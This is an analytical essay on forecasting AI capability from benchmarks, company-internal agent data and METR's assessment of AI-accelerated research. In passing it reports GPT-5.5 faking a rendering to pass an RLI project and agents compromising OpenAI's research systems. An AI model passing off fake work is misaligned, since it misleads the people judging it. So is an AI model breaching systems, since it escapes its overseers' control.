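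A forecaster could have done about as well without any scores, using only the time benchmarks usually take to saturate. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that scores get too close to the top to separate models. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give a figure of two years in many cases in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated 14 months after its release.

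### What a percentage leaves out

A benchmark score depends on how difficulty is distributed across the questions. If they are all about equally hard, a small improvement in ability can take a model from nearly 0 to nearly 100 per cent. If half are easy and half are extremely hard, the score rises to 50 per cent and stays there for a long time, even as ability improves steadily. Someone who fitted an S-curve to the scores during that plateau would wrongly conclude that the ceiling was 50 per cent.

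Low first scores also come partly from how people build benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam tested candidate questions on leading models and discarded those the models could answer. A model sometimes fails a question by chance and gets it right the next time, so scores on the remaining questions can rise a little without any progress. More importantly, this filtering set the starting point, so a score near zero did not show that models were at an early stage of progress.

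Percentage scores near zero can hide large differences in ability. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked judges which of two AI systems had come closer to completing each project, and turned the answers into ratings like those in chess. Manus, which completed 2.5 per cent of projects, had a rating of 509, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 0.8 per cent, had 411. The 98-point gap means Manus should win about 64 per cent of comparisons between the two. ChatGPT agent had a higher rating than Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite completing fewer projects.

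Guessing distorts the low scores too. About a quarter of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are multiple-choice, usually with at least five options, so random guessing could score nearly 5 per cent. If 5 points of a model's 8 per cent came from guessing, it answered only about 3 per cent of the questions correctly without guessing. The rise from 8 to 20 per cent would then be a fivefold increase in correct answers without guessing, compared with a 2.5-fold increase in the score.

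Wrong answer keys matter most when scores are near the maximum. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version came out on 12 June and addressed errors in 42 per cent of them. If a third of a test's answers are wrong, a perfect solver gets 67 per cent. A model at 50 per cent then has three-quarters of the achievable score, so its odds are 3, but a forecaster using the raw score would calculate 1. The corrections probably account for part of FrontierMath's jump from 31 to 88 per cent. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one public problem contained a mistake, and several models had correctly answered it as written.

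Humanity's Last Exam has the same weakness. In 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicts the official answers to 29 per cent of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's maintainers estimated about 18 per cent for such questions. On either estimate, a model that scored 90 per cent on them would probably be reproducing some of the wrong answers.

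The test set-up can affect a score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, replaced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2026, and leading models initially scored below 1 per cent. EconoTimes (2026) reports that by October OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter for the provider's system. A forecast based on the first score would put completion some way off, even though the benchmark was effectively complete by the second.

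### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids the ceiling of any single test by combining many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which resembles the method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

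score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

and the odds are therefore e^(α(C − D)). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI's software looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Models that took both an old test and a new one link the two, so the scale can continue after everyone has saturated the old test.

If capability rises by the same number of points each year, the odds on every benchmark double at regular intervals, as they do in the logistic forecasts above. The doubling time differs between benchmarks because their slopes differ. Epoch AI plots each benchmark's curve and notes that steep curves suggest quick saturation.

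The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The index rose by about 17 points a year between the first two models and about 19 points a year between the second and third. Scores on individual benchmarks look much more erratic, so a forecaster would have a steadier trend to extend by projecting the index and then converting the result back into benchmark scores.

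Unlike a percentage score, the index has no fixed total, so forecasters have to choose a threshold for completion, as they do for transistors. The size of a point also depends on the statistical model. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain as going from 85 to 100. The essay also argues that people choose new benchmarks in response to what current models can do, so an apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from the measurement. I think this is a serious problem for claims about acceleration, but less so for the claim that capability has kept rising.

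Using a single number also assumes that models good at one thing are good at everything, which is roughly true. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and only a slightly lower one between benchmarks from different fields. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software, compared with 167 on software for the older Claude Fable 5.1.

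### The Remote Labor Index

The RLI comes closest of the four benchmarks to paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with the data company Scale AI. They recruited 358 freelancers through the website Upwork and paid them an average of $41 per sample of past work. They checked 550 projects, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240, which cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

Each project contains the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the finished product that a professional delivered. On average, the projects took the professionals 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. Together, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work, worth $143,991.

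An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Judges do not use a detailed checklist, because Mazeika and colleagues found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The judges agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but nearly all the work was bad, and judges who rejected everything would have agreed every time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves. In the first tests, 46 per cent of deliverables were of poor quality, 36 per cent were incomplete and 18 per cent had corrupted or unusable files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes. The successes were mostly audio, images, reports and simple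 data graphics. They also tended to be cheaper projects, as Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects but only 1.2 per cent of their dollar value.

Part of the later rise came from better testing conditions. The original budget was $30 a project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the conditions for the July 2026 results as a budget of $50 a project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, with up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. A real company would also use such methods, so the higher scores are fair, but the trend reflects changes in models, software and spending together. Fable 5's first published score, 16.1 per cent, covered only 218 of the projects. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that counting the other 22 as failures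 would have given 14.6 per cent.

People still have to judge the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, while human judges gave it 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model.

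The time a person needs for a project is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased, so a time horizon would be meaningless here. The models still fail at transcribing music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

The six-step method, applied to the RLI today, gives an early finish date of March 2027, because the score doubled every 3.2 months from October 2025 to November 2026. The odds doubled every 2.7 months, which gives a middle date of December 2027 for reaching 95 per cent. At the slower rate of the first four months, that date would be December 2028. This range is probably too narrow, since it is based on only thirteen months of data. A second professional would fail some comparisons with the first one's work, so the practical ceiling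 may be below 95 per cent.

### How forecasters did

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and 52 per cent by 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3 per cent, almost what they had expected for 2025. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but by less, predicting 57 per cent when the actual score was 67.5 per cent. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate tampering.

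The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 and later checked the forecasts whose outcomes were known. Both the AI experts and the superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests) had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3 per cent.

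Some forecasts have also overestimated progress. Humanity's Last Exam called it plausible that models would pass 50 per cent by the end of 2025. The best scores by then were around 40 per cent without tools and close to 50 per cent with them.

More recent forecasts have also been too low, but by less. In February 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* had a median forecast of about 30 per cent for the end of the year, and gave a 33 per cent chance to a score of 40 or more. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 per cent is in that range, though the market counts only scores released by Scale AI or the Center for AI Safety. In May, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* had a median forecast in the high sixties and gave a 4 per cent chance to a score of 90 or more. OpenAI reported 98 per cent four months later. The low forecast is understandable,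 since most of the scores the traders had seen came from a test full of errors.

All of this evidence is thin. Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few resolved forecasts to show who is well calibrated, and the questions overlap so much that one surprising model can make a whole group of forecasts wrong.

### When the score reaches 100

Benchmarks meet four of the five conditions for a completion forecast reasonably well. The total is fixed, apart from corrections and errors in the answer key. Few doublings usually remain, and the causes of progress are the same as for the time horizon. The remaining questions are almost by definition harder than the solved ones, but scores still rose on these four benchmarks.

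Percentage scores on AI benchmarks fail the condition about measuring what people want. FrontierMath shows this best, because mathematicians have a clear idea of what comes after it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra, which had almost finished Tier 4, solved 3 per cent of them, and the other four models solved none. Solving even two open problems unaided is remarkable, but scores on the new test are still about where scores on the old test began.

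A perfect score on the RLI would mean more, since clients pay for this kind of work. But the RLI excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply full automation of a profession. For example, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on OpenAI's GDPval, a test of tasks from many occupations, soon after the test's release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

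## AI at work inside companies

Much of the work inside a company lacks the complete instructions and agreed way to judge the result that benchmark tasks have. The best public figures on how well AI does such work are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November study of the tasks that the company's researchers hand to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help finished 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

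The share doubled in seven months, so another doubling at that pace would bring it to 92 per cent in May 2027. Kurzweil reasoned the same way about the genome, but the letters of a genome are much easier to count than successful pieces of research.

### How OpenAI measured success

*Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the series that OpenAI published in September, describes how the company makes such estimates. An AI classifier labels each task a success or a failure based on evidence of how it turned out. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and leaves out those with uncertain outcomes.

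Each step could introduce errors. OpenAI estimates how long people would take, whereas METR times them on most of its tasks. AI judges can be too generous. On the Remote Labor Index, one gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that human judges did. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also skew the success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier can classify 60 tasks out of 100, and 46 per cent of those succeeded. The success rate for all 100 could then be anywhere from 28 to 68 per cent. If such errors stayed the same from March to October, they would distort the level more than the trend.

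The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI puts the rate at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and at 25 per cent for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The odds of success are therefore about eleven times as high for monitoring, or 3.5 doublings.

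Because of these differences, the average can change when researchers delegate different work. If 10 per cent of tasks were monitoring and the rest were inference code, these two rates would give an average of 30 per cent. With 40 per cent monitoring, the average would be 47 per cent, even if the agents had not improved. The September report shows a notable increase in monitoring between January and August, which may account for some of the rise. But researchers have also been delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving each new agent the same sample of old tasks.

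### Two finish dates

As the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent, the odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85. That is 1.5 doublings in seven months, or one every 4.6 months. Reaching a 95 per cent success rate, or odds of 19, would take another 4.5 doublings, or about 21 months at the same pace. The table applies both methods to OpenAI's figures.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 | 100%, if the share keeps doubling | 95%, if the odds keep doubling |
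|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | May 2027 | May 2028 |

The two methods already give different forecasts for May 2027. Doubling the share of two-to-four-hour tasks gives 92 per cent, while extending the odds gives 71 per cent.

Both dates are tentative. Under both methods, the longer tasks finish before the shorter ones, which is hard to believe, so at least one of the two trends will probably change. Each trend is also based on only two readings. If both readings for the shorter tasks were wrong by three percentage points in opposite directions, the date for 95 per cent could be as early as the beginning of 2028 or as late as spring 2029.

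### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that company data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons and compared them with horizons from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80 per cent success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The best model from any company on 1 September had a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

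Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. The horizons below are a rough check of this, calculated from METR's equation for the odds of success, (h/t)^β, by treating OpenAI's two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
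| β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80 per cent horizons are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than two hours, but the one for October is close to Naam's figure of 12 minutes. They support his claim that this horizon has grown slowly. But the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than the 3.6 to 4.3 months METR has measured recently. So whether the gap is widening quickly depends largely on the success rate a forecaster chooses.

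Naam lists three objections to his argument. One is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure to convert into hours, because it combines many subjects and GPT-6 Astra scores six points lower on software than on mathematics. But six points is about four months of progress on the index, which changes the horizon by a factor of roughly two, so this can explain only a small part of a 33-fold gap. There is also a gap without the index, since METR directly measured an 80 per cent horizon of just over an hour for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, about five times OpenAI's internal figure from months later.

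Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. This could explain much of the 133-fold gap, which compares the best model from any company with OpenAI's internal results. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, because both figures are for OpenAI's models. Naam says Anthropic has not released data of the same detail and quality, so outsiders can't calculate a comparable ratio for it.

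The strongest objection is that some tasks may be impossible. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but researchers may ask for something that depends on a missing file or a mistaken assumption. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent must complete 89 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. This raises the required odds of success on those requests from 4 to 8, which at a β of 0.66 shortens the 80 per cent horizon almost threefold. If one request in five is impossible, the agent must complete all the others to reach 80 per cent.

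Impossible tasks would also help explain why the 80 per cent horizon hardly grew while the 50 per cent horizon more than doubled. But agents that make occasional careless mistakes on tasks of every length would produce the same pattern. OpenAI could find out which it is by giving people a sample of the tasks that agents failed. In October, agents failed to finish 54 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. If more than a tenth of those failures were on impossible tasks, over 5 per cent of all two-to-four-hour tasks would be impossible, and agents could never reach the 95 per cent in the forecast above.

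Two other factors may make the gap look larger than it is. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who already knows the code. If newcomers take five times as long, the 33-fold gap shrinks to less than sevenfold. Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. If the same is true at OpenAI, a model with a 12-minute horizon is almost as capable as one with a 30-minute horizon, and a 30-minute horizon would make the gap only 13-fold. Ordinary errors in METR's human times matter less, since ErnestScribbler found that even a large systematic error would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

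Even a much smaller gap would delay a completion forecast. A sevenfold gap would take nearly three doublings to close, or ten months at METR's latest rate, and a 33-fold gap would take five doublings, or 18 months. If models reach a one-month horizon on METR's tests in spring 2027, they will probably not reach it on company work until 2028 or later. The delay could be much longer at 80 per cent success, because the internal horizon has grown so slowly at that level.

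### Work that is hard to score

OpenAI's success rates are weak evidence about research judgement, because researchers rarely delegate it. In the September report, high-level planning is a very small fraction of what agents write. METR tested judgement more directly by asking models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of those evaluations useful.

A score of zero still leaves the models' ability uncertain. If METR had scored 20 designs and found none useful, for example, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. On several benchmarks, models' scores rose from a few per cent to more than 50 per cent within about a year.

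But reinforcement learning, which drove much of that progress, is harder to use here because companies may have to wait months to learn whether a research direction was good, and even then people may disagree. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks.

Work that agents can't do limits how much they can speed up research. Suppose agents do 70 per cent of a project ten times as fast as people, and people do the remaining 30 per cent at their usual speed. The project then takes 37 per cent of the original time, so research goes 2.7 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would raise this only to 3.3 times. OpenAI wrote in September that it expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks.

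### AI that speeds up AI research

Poor judgement and messy work would make benchmark-based forecasts too early. The forecasts could also be too late if AI speeds up AI research, making each doubling faster than the last.

METR looked for this effect inside Anthropic and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR also reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not be surprising.

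The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

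Some of the increase may also have been a single jump. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump brings the finish date forward once, while a higher growth rate shortens every remaining doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out a jump with no change in the growth rate.

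METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI. That share is very uncertain, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

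Anthropic's own public estimate was lower. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Because Anthropic published no number, readers of the public version could not tell whether the speed-up was close to 2 or only 1.2. Mowshowitz notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

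The 21-month forecast for two-to-four-hour tasks already includes whatever help agents were giving OpenAI's researchers between March and October, so shortening it to account for that help would count the speed-up twice. The forecast is too long only if the help keeps increasing. Agents would reach 95 per cent in about 17 months if each doubling of the odds took 10 per cent less time than the last, and in about 25 months if new bottlenecks made each doubling take 10 per cent longer.

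### When AI might automate research

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and finds that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation of research plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These dates depend heavily on what counts as automation. OpenAI says it has already reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But if OpenAI's October success rates keep falling in the same way as tasks get longer, agents would complete a 24-hour task without help only about one time in six. A system can therefore qualify as an intern long before it can work reliably alone. METR's twofold estimate also covers well-specified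 tasks and leaves out choosing what to work on.

The remaining work is also probably harder than the work agents do now. Agents have removed some obstacles, such as waiting for help with broken research software. OpenAI reports that fewer people came to several teams' troubleshooting sessions in 2026, and that one team stopped holding them. But deciding which ideas deserve a large training run is a different kind of problem, and progress on fixing software faults is weak evidence that agents will soon be good at it.

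The causes of progress look fairly secure for the next year, but they are expensive. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest use at $23,000 a day. OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. However, the company's computing power has grown significantly over the same period, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

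Companies can also decide to slow down. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it placed further restrictions on its Astra models, and the computing power used for their reinforcement learning fell 59 per cent in a week. Other models used more, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow research as a whole.

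In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding is the best available evidence that the trend's cause can last, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.
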